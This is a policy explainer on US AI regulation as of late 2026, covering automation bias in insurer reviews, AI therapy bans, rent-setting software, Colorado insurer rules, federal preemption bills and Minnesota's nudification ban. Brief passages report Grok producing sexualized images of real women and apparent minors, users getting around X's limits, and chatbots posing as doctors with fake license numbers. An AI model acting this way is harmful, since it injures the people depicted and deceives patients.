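Requiring a human reviewer helps only if the reviewer sometimes disagrees with the software. Cigna's doctors had signed every denial. SB 1120 sets no minimum time for a review, and neither does the California Department of Insurance's 2025 guidance on the law, *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management*. At five minutes each, the 300,000 Cigna claims would have taken 25,000 hours to review, or two months of full-time work for about 75 doctors. Insurers therefore have a strong financial reason to keep reviews short.

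Experiments show that even experts tend to follow a computer's advice, a habit called automation bias. In a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside ratings that they believed came from AI. The least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the suggested rating was correct and 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. The same year, Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 clinicians to diagnose the causes of patients' breathing failure. Advice from a deliberately biased model cut their accuracy by about 11 percentage points from a baseline of 73%, and showing them an explanation of the model's reasoning did not solve the problem.

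People catch some errors in automated scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, after a glitch had produced some wrong risk scores. They found that the workers were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones. The workers had other information about each family and could override the score.

Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to detect fraud. The state later reviewed the cases and found that about 85% of some 40,000 fraud findings made by the computer alone were wrong, compared with about 44% of some 22,600 findings in which a person had taken part. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap does not measure exactly how much the staff helped. Staff seem to have prevented many errors but missed many others.

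The evidence supports requiring a reviewer who has time, independent information and authority. Outsiders cannot tell whether an insurer's reviewers have these. Regulators could learn more by comparing how often denials made with and without AI are overturned on appeal. The reports that Maryland and Washington collect are a first step.

### Banned uses: therapy and rent setting

Legislators banned some uses of AI even with human review. Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but may not let it communicate therapeutically with clients, make independent treatment decisions or "detect emotions or mental states". AI may draft a treatment plan if the therapist reviews and approves it. Using AI to record or transcribe a session requires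 the client's written consent. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

Nevada's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) prohibits companies from offering AI "specifically programmed" to provide what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it, or from claiming that their AI can provide such care. The maximum penalty is $15,000 per violation. Therapists may use AI only for administrative tasks, and public schools may not use it in place of counselors.

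*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, November 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont alongside these two. The laws it counts as bans are quite different. According to Silverboard and colleagues, Tennessee prohibits companies from presenting AI as a qualified mental health professional, while Maine restricts how licensed professionals may use it.

The Illinois and Nevada laws probably do not cover the products that many distressed people use. A general chatbot such as ChatGPT is not specifically programmed for therapy, and Illinois exempts self-help materials that do not claim to be therapy. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that some therapy apps had blocked users in states with bans, while others had made no changes and were waiting for clearer rules.

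Critics argue that the bans come too early. The Reason Foundation's *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* warns that the state could deny residents a safe and effective new treatment. Some evidence supports this concern. In a 2025 trial of 210 adults by researchers at Dartmouth College, people who used a chatbot called Therabot reported an average 51% drop in depression symptoms, a much larger improvement than in the comparison group. But that group was on a waiting list and received no treatment, and the researchers monitored the conversations for safety. The trial therefore provides little evidence about unsupervised apps. It is a better argument against the part of the Illinois law that stops therapists from offering such a chatbot even under close supervision.

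Utah, by contrast, is running a pilot program that lets AI renew certain routine prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions without involving a doctor.

In housing, the main target has been RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department sued the company in 2024, alleging that its use of confidential data from competing landlords helped them avoid competing on price. RealPage answered that landlords were free to reject its recommendations. In December 2024, the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated that such software cost tenants in affected apartments an average of $70 a month. In a settlement announced in November 2025, RealPage agreed to limits on its use of competing landlords' current private data.

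In 2024 San Francisco became the first city to ban rent-setting software of this kind, and Philadelphia, Minneapolis and others followed. In October 2025 New York became the first state to ban it. RealPage sued the following month, arguing that the law violates its right to free speech. California's restrictions are narrower. Since January 2026 its antitrust law has prohibited using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or coercing someone into adopting the price it recommends, according to Orrick. The law does not seem to cover a landlord who freely follows the recommendation without any agreement.

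A human reviewer would do little to solve this problem, because tenants still pay more if every landlord in a neighborhood carefully considers and then accepts recommendations based on the others' private data.

### Colorado's tests for insurers

Colorado has regulated insurers' algorithms since 2021, three years before it passed its general AI law. The Colorado Revised Statutes' *Insurers' use of external consumer data and information sources* (2021) bars insurers from using outside data, such as credit scores, shopping habits and court records, or models that use it, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability and other traits. Discrimination is unfair if the data correlates with a protected trait and leads to a disproportionately bad outcome for a group, beyond what the group's losses and costs reasonably explain. For example, if a factor raises one group's premiums by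 12% but that group's claims cost only 5% more, the remaining difference could be unfair.

Colorado's first rule under the law took effect in November 2023 and covered life insurers. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) extended it to auto and health insurers from October 15, 2025. Companies must keep an inventory of their data sources and models, put the board or one of its committees in charge of oversight, and take responsibility for their vendors' tools. They also need a system for finding and correcting racial discrimination. At a health insurer, a medical provider must be ultimately responsible for any denial of prior authorization made with the help of such models.

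The rule does not explain how to test for discrimination. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx* proposed a method for life insurers. An insurer would estimate each applicant's race from their name and location, which New York City's hiring audits do not allow. It would then compare approval rates by race, adjusting for factors such as age and tobacco use. It would test further only if a gap was statistically significant and at least five percentage points.

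Suppose an insurer approves 90% of 10,000 white applicants and 86% of 1,000 Black applicants, and the adjustments make no difference. A gap this large would almost never arise by chance, but the testing would stop because the gap is under five points. Black applicants would still be 40% more likely to be rejected. Testing would also stop for a small insurer that approved 90% of 400 white applicants and 82% of 50 Black applicants, because chance could plausibly explain the eight-point gap.

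The next step, by contrast, was too strict. The insurer would run its statistical model with and without race and compare the weight given to each outside data source. The state would treat a source as unfairly discriminatory if its weight differed at all. Adding race to a model nearly always shifts the other weights slightly, so almost any source could fail. A workable rule would need to allow small differences at this step and set a lower threshold for rejections at the first.

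Colorado never adopted the draft. In June 2026 it reissued a bulletin confirming that insurers need not describe any such tests in their annual reports until the state sets standards, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*. Five years after the law passed, insurers must manage a risk that the state has not told them how to measure. Their reports are confidential, and private plaintiffs cannot use the state's copies as evidence.

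### California's privacy rules on automated decisions

Starting January 1, 2027, the California Privacy Protection Agency's rules will give job applicants notice, an explanation and a way to opt out of automated decisions. The rules also cover decisions about lending and other financial services, housing, education and health care. A business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. For uses that began before 2026, businesses have until the end of 2027 to complete the required risk assessments. Orrick puts the maximum penalty at $7,500 per violation.

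The rules apply only if the software replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A company can avoid them by using a reviewer who understands the output, considers it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. This standard requires more than a signature, but the company itself judges whether its reviewers meet it. Alabama's opt-out right, which begins in May 2027, is easier to avoid because it covers only decisions that are solely automated.

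Lenders may also be less affected than the list of covered decisions suggests. California's privacy law exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law covers, which includes much of what a bank collects for a loan. It has a similar exemption for medical records.

### State agencies' own systems

New York passed a law on its agencies' automated systems in December 2024. It originally called for regular bias testing and generally required meaningful human review when an agency used software to decide on benefits or rights. Amendments in early 2025 narrowed the law, which now relies largely on protections for state workers and public inventories of agencies' tools. Connecticut's 2023 law goes further by requiring agencies to assess whether their AI systems cause unlawful discrimination.

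California requires its technology department to list every high-risk automated system that state agencies use or propose, but the list depends on what the agencies report. In 2025 CalMatters reported that the department had found none, although the state's unemployment agency had used software to flag fraud and wrongly stopped payments on about 600,000 legitimate claims during the pandemic. A rule requiring a person to check each accusation, which Michigan might also have needed, would have protected those claimants better than a list.

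### Enforcement under ordinary consumer law

States did not need an AI statute to reach their best-known settlements over AI in medicine and lending. In September 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarizes patients' records for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised that its software had a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, meaning it almost never made a serious false statement. The attorney general alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate and that advertising it violated the state's law on deceptive trade practices.

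Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. For five years, it must explain how it calculates any accuracy figures it advertises or hire an independent auditor to check them, and it must warn customers about known harmful uses. The explanation matters because showing with 95% confidence that the severe error rate is below 1 in 100,000 would require checking about 300,000 summaries and finding no severe errors.

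In July 2025 Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. The attorney general alleged that Earnest's model scored applicants partly by the average loan default rate at their college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. The state also alleged that Earnest had automatically rejected applicants who lacked at least a green card and had not tested its models for unfair results. The company denied the allegations but agreed to test its models, keep written controls on its use of AI and report to the state.

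The Earnest case shows that a state can demand testing under laws that don't mention AI. But an attorney general must first discover the problem, and a settlement binds only the company that signs it. In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character.AI, whose chatbots had posed as licensed doctors. A month later, *Multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors* (White, 2026) reported that chatbots on five other sites had given a reporter fake Pennsylvania medical license numbers.

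## 2025 to 2026: the federal effort to override state AI laws

Congress could override most state laws on hiring software and automated decisions with a single statute. Republican leaders and the White House have tried several times since 2025 to get one, but Congress had passed none by December 2026. The first proposal would have suspended nearly all state regulation of AI for ten years. The House bills of 2026 are mostly about how companies build and test the most advanced models.

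### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's budget bill with a clause that stopped states from enforcing laws that restrict or regulate AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems" for ten years. The clause exempted laws that made it easier to use AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. It would have suspended New York City's bias audits and the hiring law that Illinois had just passed. The House also exempted general laws that treat AI like any other technology, and laws with criminal penalties. Virginia could therefore have kept prosecuting people who share sexual deepfakes, but it was less certain that people in California could still have sued over them.

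Senate Republicans rewrote the clause because they were using a procedure that lets a budget bill pass with a simple majority but excludes provisions that aren't about money. Their version, released on June 5, tied the ten-year pause to $500 million in new broadband grants, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*.

Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* lists 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among the moratorium's opponents. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, worried about its effect on state child safety and privacy laws. She and Ted Cruz of Texas, its main sponsor, negotiated a five-year version that exempted some of those laws if they did not put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, said the new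 version did "nothing to protect kids or consumers", according to IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*.

Blackburn then abandoned her own compromise and joined Cantwell in proposing to delete the clause. The Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1 early on July 1, 2025. Not all 99 senators opposed federal preemption, since even Cruz voted to delete the clause once the deal had collapsed.

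### The executive order of December 2025

Republican leaders next tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill and failed. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which gave federal agencies a series of tasks:

| Agency | Task | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws | January 10, 2026 | Set up in January |
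| Commerce Department | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | March 11 | Missed |
| Commerce Department | Deny some broadband money to states on the list | March 11 | Missed |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when the federal ban on deception overrides state laws that make AI alter "truthful outputs" | March 11 | Missed |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Consider a national disclosure standard for AI models | 90 days after the list appears | Depends on the list |

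Agencies had still not completed or announced the three March tasks on April 24, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026). The delay in publishing Commerce's list of state laws held up the rest of the plan, because Commerce can't penalize the listed states, and the FCC's deadline doesn't start, until the list exists. Commerce also had to choose between naming a few broad statutes and including the many narrower ones on deepfakes, chatbots and hiring, as Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* pointed out. A long list would have included laws that Republican legislatures had passed.

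### Why the order did not cancel any state law

Trump's executive order on AI cannot by itself override state laws, because an executive order only tells federal officials what to do, and only the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties take priority over state law. Trump in effect acknowledged this limit by directing two advisers, in the order, to draft a statute that would preempt state laws. Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025) describes the order as an attempt to establish federal supremacy over state AI regulation. Illinois's hiring law took effect as planned, three weeks after Trump signed the order.

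That leaves the executive branch with lawsuits, conditions on grants and agency rules.

A lawsuit can defeat a state law only if the law already conflicts with the Constitution or a federal rule. The order's first suggested argument, that state laws unlawfully regulate interstate commerce, has been hard to win since the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling in National Pork Producers Council v. Ross. Its second, that existing federal regulations preempt state laws, is difficult because few federal regulations cover AI. In its first case, against Colorado, the Justice Department relied on equal protection instead. It has also filed in xAI's suit over Minnesota's ban on nudification tools. Even a weak suit can influence a legislature that would rather not defend its law.

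The order would deny listed states the federal broadband money that is not needed for building networks, which Baker Botts estimates at about $21 billion in total. Split evenly, that would be $420 million per state, compared with $10 million under the Senate's moratorium. Other agencies must consider whether they can require states to promise not to enforce their AI laws while receiving a grant.

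An agency can make broadband money depend on a state's AI laws only if Congress has authorized that condition. The Supreme Court also requires grant conditions to be clear, related to the purpose of the money and not so harsh that states have no real choice. A law on hiring software has little to do with laying cable, so the order requires the Commerce Department to explain how a patchwork of AI laws threatens the broadband program. The failed moratorium doesn't help the government's case, because it suggests that its sponsors thought they needed a new statute to link broadband money to AI laws, though courts give little weight to bills that did not pass.

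Agency rules are probably the weakest of the three. A regulation can preempt state law, but the order asks the FTC only for a policy statement, which does not bind courts. The order's theory is that a state law may force an AI model to deceive people, which federal law forbids. That hardly describes the state hiring laws, since an employer that stops its software from penalizing career breaks isn't deceiving anyone. The FCC regulates communications networks, and in January 2025 a federal appeals court held that it could not treat internet providers as it treats telephone companies. The FCC would have an even harder time establishing authority over AI models.

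Companies still had to comply with state law in the meantime. A few days before the March deadline, S&P Global's *Companies face compliance limbo as Trump administration targets state AI laws* (2026) reported that some were unsure which rules would last.

### From "undue burdens" to model development

On March 20, 2026, the White House released the draft policy that the order had called for. Its recommendations are not binding (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026, *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*). In the four-page document, the White House asks Congress to preempt state AI laws "that impose undue burdens" (eWeek's *Trump Releases Federal AI Blueprint to Shape US Tech Policy*). States would keep their general laws on children, fraud and consumer protection, and would still decide how to use AI themselves in areas such as policing and schools. They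 could no longer regulate AI development, which the White House calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon" (Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*).

The document also calls on Congress to bar states from penalizing developers for what other people do with their models. That could cover laws that penalize the maker of an image generator for fake nudes its users create. It is unclear which other laws would count as "undue burdens." For example, a state would consider a required notice to job applicants a light burden, but a vendor selling in 50 states might disagree.

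Two days earlier, Blackburn had released her own draft, the Trump America AI Act, which has similar aims but would also repeal Section 230, according to Alston & Bird. A judge struck down California's duties for platforms that host election deepfakes under Section 230, so in that respect her bill would give states more power, though the First Amendment objections would remain.

The first bipartisan proposal came on June 4, 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026). Section 121 would bar states and cities from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The ban would end after three years unless Congress renewed it. It would not affect general laws, common law claims such as negligence, or rules on activities "upon or after the deployment"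 of a model, meaning its release for others to use.

In exchange, the sponsors proposed requiring developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and submit to independent audits twice a year. State attorneys general could help enforce these duties. Trahan's office said the draft would replace the laws on advanced models in California, New York and Illinois, as well as a California law on disclosing training data and part of another California law on marking AI-generated content, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Of these laws, only the one on marking content is aimed at deepfakes.

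The line between developing a model and using it is not always clear. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that many state laws cover both, and that a chatbot law could regulate development if it required changes to training or testing before release. Companies publish the summaries required by California's data law when they release a product, yet the sponsors count that law as a rule on development. A vendor could then argue that Colorado's 2026 law also regulates development, because it makes developers tell customers what categories of data they trained on. Colorado would have the better argument, since its duty arises when a developer supplies a product for decisions about people, and the draft protects rules on offering and distributing AI.

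Safety groups opposed the trade. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said it would turn a floor for state laws into "a federal ceiling". *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) argues that the draft was the best federal plan yet for advanced models, but that its preemption clause made it harmful on balance unless Congress narrowed it. NetChoice, a tech industry group, objected instead to what it called an aggressive auditing regime.

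The sponsors introduced a smaller bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. It would override state laws only on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for the most advanced models, and would generally leave regulation of AI use to the states, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Later that month, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that Congress was unlikely to pass anything important on AI before the midterm elections.

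### Bills before Congress in December 2026

By early December the three leading proposals on advanced AI would all have left stronger state laws in force, according to Transformer, a publication on AI policy, in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would give the government that power without setting binding federal safety standards.
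- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require federal approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable to third parties for their models' unintended actions.

These bills would leave stronger state laws in place, the opposite of what the White House asked for. Blackburn's draft and the White House proposal still call for preemption.

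Two narrower bills deal with deepfakes. In January 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people who make or share them, adding a federal claim to the existing state ones, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act would ban deceptive AI-generated media about candidates for federal office. Because it would become part of the federal campaign finance statute, which overrides state law on federal elections, it could displace state deepfake laws in races for Congress but not in races for governor. It would also face the free speech objections that defeated California's law.

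Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again.

### Which state laws were at risk

| Proposal | Child safety | Deepfakes | Hiring software | States' own use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium (House version, 2025) | No special exemption | Crimes safe, civil claims in doubt | AI-specific laws suspended | No special exemption |
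| Executive order (December 2025) | Outside the statute it proposes | Not mentioned | Colorado's 2024 law singled out | Outside the statute it proposes |
| White House proposal (March 2026) | General laws safe | General fraud laws safe, liability for toolmakers at risk | General discrimination law safe, AI-specific duties at risk | Safe |
| House draft (June 2026) | Safe, unless a law governs training | Safe, except part of California's law on marking content | Mostly safe | Safe |
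| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |

The exemptions in the executive order limit only what Trump's advisers may ask Congress to preempt, so the Justice Department can still sue over a child safety law. The order also doesn't rule out a suit against a state for restricting its own police, though such a suit is hard to imagine.

Only the moratorium would clearly have stopped New York City's audits or California's privacy rules on automated decisions. Since June 2026, the House bills have targeted laws on advanced models and would leave in place nearly all laws on deepfakes, police software, hiring and health insurance.

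### The case for one national rule

Supporters make three separate arguments, and they do not all support the same bill.

The most common argument for overriding state AI laws is the cost of compliance. An employer that uses the same screening software in New York City, Illinois and Colorado must follow three sets of rules on notices, and only one of the three requires an audit. In a letter to the Commerce Department published by Rep. Gabe Evans's office, members of Congress called this kind of patchwork a threat to American leadership in AI and argued that existing general laws already protect consumers from many AI risks.

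There are few good estimates of what the patchwork of state AI laws costs. In 2022 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that favors preemption, estimated that 50 different state privacy laws would cost out-of-state businesses $98 billion to $112 billion a year, including at least $20 billion for small firms. That estimate covers privacy laws rather than AI laws, and it assumes that every state passes one, though only about 20 have. California's privacy agency first estimated that its new rules, which also cover cybersecurity audits, would cost about $3.5 billion in the first year, then cut the estimate to about $1.2 billion after narrowing the rules. Those figures measure the cost of one state's rules, whereas the cost of a patchwork is only the extra expense caused by differences between states. A strict national rule could cost more than several lenient state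 ones.

The second argument is that small firms can't hire lawyers in every state. This argument is strong for hiring laws, since Illinois exempts almost nobody, but weak for the laws on advanced models that the 2026 House bills would replace, because those laws put their heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The bills would relieve the companies best able to cope and leave small employers with the same three sets of rules.

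The interstate argument fits those bills much better. A company trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so one state's rule on training affects customers in all the others. Obernolte and Trahan wrote that "risks created by AI don't stop at state lines", according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). A deepfake prosecution has no comparable effect, and neither does a hiring notice, which a company can change from state to state.

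Even for advanced models, the existing state laws differ less than the word "patchwork" suggests. The laws in California, New York and Illinois all rely on safety plans, transparency and incident reports, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. California allows 15 days to report a serious incident, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, so a company that always reports within 72 hours meets all three deadlines. The problem would be more serious if 20 states wrote such laws, or if two states imposed conflicting requirements.

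### The case for state action

The strongest argument for the states is that Congress has offered little to replace their laws. The moratorium would have suspended state laws without setting any federal rules. Congress made sharing sexual deepfakes of adults a crime six years after Virginia did, and it still has not passed a general law on automated decisions. Under the moratorium, a rejected job applicant would have had to rely on older discrimination laws that federal agencies were enforcing less and less. The argument is weaker against the June draft, which includes federal duties.

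States also already license the doctors and therapists, and regulate the insurers, who use these tools. Under a 1945 federal law, an act of Congress does not override state insurance law unless the act specifically relates to insurance, so Colorado's rules on insurers' algorithms might have survived even the moratorium.

State laws can also be corrected faster than federal ones. Colorado replaced its broad AI law within two years, before enforcing it. A federal court blocked most of California's 2024 election deepfake law about two weeks after the governor signed it. A mistake in a federal statute would have applied nationwide, and Congress might have taken a decade to fix it. But companies had already spent money preparing for Colorado's first law, and most of that money was wasted.

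### How states responded

Most state legislatures kept working on AI legislation after Trump's order. Dozens of states were moving ahead with AI bills when the Commerce Department missed its deadline in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Bid to Block State AI Rules Hits Deadline* (2026). New York's governor signed a law on advanced models eight days after the order. Illinois enacted a similar law in July 2026 that requires independent audits, which neither California nor New York does, and Connecticut passed its law on AI and employment. States also kept passing laws on deepfakes and on AI in health insurance.

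Some states scaled back their AI legislation. Virginia's SB 384 would have created a licensing system for independent AI auditors, much like the one in the June draft, but the version that passed only orders a study, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Colorado dropped its duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination after the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit, though state leaders had wanted changes since 2024.

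In February 2026 the White House told Utah legislators that it opposed HB 286, a Republican's bill on safety plans for advanced AI models, and called it "unfixable". The bill did not pass. In Florida the Senate approved AI protections that Governor Ron DeSantis supported, but state House leaders preferred to leave the subject to the federal government, and the regular session ended without a law.

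Utah is the clearest case of direct pressure, and it suggests that the order has worked best on Republican legislators who depend on the president's goodwill. They had reason to listen, however a court might have ruled on the order. Democratic states with the strictest laws had much less to lose, apart from the broadband money.

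## 2026: Minnesota's ban on nudification tools and the xAI lawsuit

Most state laws on sexual deepfakes punish the person who makes or shares the image. In May 2026 Minnesota became the first state to ban nudification tools, which turn an ordinary photo into a fake nude or sexual image. The law penalizes the company that provides the tool. MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* describes this as a shift from prohibiting harmful conduct to targeting the technology behind it.

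Nudification tools require almost no skill to use. A typical program marks out the clothes in a photo, erases that area and generates a body to fill it, based on the pictures it was trained on.

Jessica Guistolise told a committee of the Minnesota House in February 2026 that someone she had trusted for over 20 years had made pornographic images and videos of her from a family photo on her private Facebook page. He had done the same to more than 80 other women, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). CNBC reported in 2025 that there was no evidence he had shared the pictures, and the crime Minnesota created in 2023 covers only sharing. Under Michigan's law, he could have been charged with making them. Minnesota's legislators chose to target the software instead.

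### Earlier cases against toolmakers

In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 nudification sites under California's law against unfair business practices. The sites had drawn 200 million visits in the first half of that year. By mid-2025 one operator had agreed to pay $100,000, and ten of the sites had gone offline or blocked Californians. But such operators are often anonymous or abroad, and a closed site can reopen under another name.

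Two states had already passed laws that could apply to toolmakers, but only to those who acted with intent, knowledge or recklessness. Texas's 2026 AI law forbids developing or distributing AI with the sole intent of producing child pornography or unlawful sexual deepfakes. California's 2025 amendments let victims sue people who knowingly facilitate a sexual deepfake or recklessly help someone else make or release one. Both laws apply much more clearly to a site that advertises fake nudes than to a general image generator that some customers misuse.

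### Grok in January 2026

In late December 2025 the social network X added a button that let users edit pictures with Grok, xAI's chatbot. Users began asking Grok to undress women in photos, often in public replies to the women's own posts. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images and counted people in swimwear or underwear as sexualized, so many of the 3 million were not nudes. The New York Times estimated that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days.

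Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Regulators in Britain and the European Union opened investigations, and so did California's attorney general, who ordered xAI to stop producing such images. X first limited image editing to paying users and then said it had stopped Grok from putting real people in revealing clothes, although reporters could still get around the limits.

Since then, victims have filed several lawsuits against xAI. Five children brought a class action in California, and two Arkansas families sued over images of daughters under 15. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible losses in these and other cases, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office.

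### What HF 1606 prohibits

The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* applies to anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service. The owner may not let a user nudify an image with it, or do so on a user's behalf. Nobody may advertise a service that does this. An image counts as nudified if it meets two conditions:

- it shows an intimate part that the original image of an identifiable person did not show;
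- it is so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the intimate part belongs to that person.

*Attorney General Ellison files opposition to latest X.AI attempt* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) quotes the definition of "intimate part" as "the primary genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks, or breast". The definition does not distinguish between men's and women's bodies. The person can be identifiable from the picture or from personal information displayed with it.

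The only exemption covers services that require the user's own technical or artistic skill to nudify an image. It protects traditional photo-editing software, but programs such as Photoshop now have features that change a picture from a typed request, and these might not qualify.

The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, and the money pays for services to crime victims. The person shown can sue for up to three times their actual damages, punitive damages, a court order and legal fees. Users face no penalty under this law.

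HF 1606 has none of the limits that helped Minnesota's law on real intimate images survive in *State v. Casillas*, or that Congress wrote into the TAKE IT DOWN Act:

| | Minnesota's law on real images | TAKE IT DOWN Act | HF 1606 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is liable | The person who shares the image | The person who publishes it | The company that provides the tool |
| Does an adult's consent make it lawful? | Yes | Yes | No |
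| What the defendant must know | Knew or should have known that the person did not consent | Published knowingly | Nothing |
| Exemption for matters of public interest | Yes | Yes | No |

### The lawsuit

The House passed the bill by 132 votes to 1 and the Senate by 65 to 0. Governor Tim Walz signed it on May 7, 2026, and it was due to take effect on August 1. xAI sued Attorney General Keith Ellison on July 27 and asked for an emergency order two days later.

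Judge Donovan Frank denied xAI's request on July 31. Frank wrote in his *Order* (2026) that a company that waits nearly three months to challenge a law, then files three days before it takes effect, does not seem to face immediate harm. The state contrasted xAI with the opponents of Minnesota's ban on prediction markets, which was also due to take effect on August 1. They had sued by early June and had a ruling by July 27.

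On August 18 the Justice Department filed a statement of interest, which lets it comment on a case without joining it. The department supported xAI's criticisms of the law but took no position on whether Frank should block it, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban*. Frank held a hearing the next day.

Frank denied a preliminary injunction on September 4. *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026), from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, quotes his finding that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State". He again relied on xAI's delay and found no irreparable harm. Unlike many courts, the Eighth Circuit requires plaintiffs to prove such harm separately even in free speech cases. Earlier in 2026, it upheld the refusal to block Minnesota's election deepfake law.

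xAI appealed the same day, and on October 2 the Eighth Circuit granted it an injunction while the appeal continues. The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). The judges may have thought xAI had a strong case, or they may have disagreed with Frank about the delay. In its appeal xAI disputed that it had waited too long, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports.

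The court's order probably has a narrower effect than news reports implied when they said the court had blocked the law. xAI had asked Frank to stop enforcement against xAI, so other toolmakers may still have to comply. The attorney general is the only defendant, so the order also may not stop a victim from suing xAI under the new law.

No court has decided whether the ban violates the First Amendment, whether generating an image is speech, or whether a state may hold an AI company liable for images it did not know about.

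### How much lawful material the ban covers

xAI's main argument is that the law is overbroad, because it covers even people who want the picture. At the August hearing xAI's lawyer, Robert Dunn, said the state would punish the company "for allowing a user to nudify themselves", according to The Next Web. The Justice Department objected that the law could cover an AI image of a shirtless man in a swimming pool.

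Minnesota responds that the harm lies in showing parts of a person's body that they did not choose to show. Its lawyers wrote that a photo of a swimmer in a Speedo is lawful, but a tool may not put a Speedo on someone who posed fully dressed. This reading covers the bikini pictures that made up much of the Grok episode. It also seems to cover an online shop that lets customers see themselves in its swimwear, because the result would show their inner thighs. The state suggested that adults who want a nude photo can take one, but that does not help the shop.

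The state's position on satire is harder to follow. The state argues in its brief that the ban "fully exempts" parody because a nudified image must be realistic. But it also says that someone who wants to portray a politician as a shirtless strongman may use a program like Photoshop, which would be unnecessary if parody were exempt. The statute's test is whether a viewer would believe the bare chest belongs to the politician, so the ban could cover an image even if viewers know the scene is invented, such as one of the politician boxing a bear.

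*Moody v. NetChoice*, the 2024 ruling that requires courts to weigh all of a law's applications in a facial challenge, gives Minnesota a better argument. xAI has published figures on abuse but none on lawful pictures that the ban would stop. In 2026 it suspended 50,000 accounts and made more than 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and police made 244 arrests. Many of the images behind those reports have no constitutional protection. If lawful uses are rare by comparison, the law could survive a facial challenge, and a swimwear shop or a satirist would have to challenge it separately.

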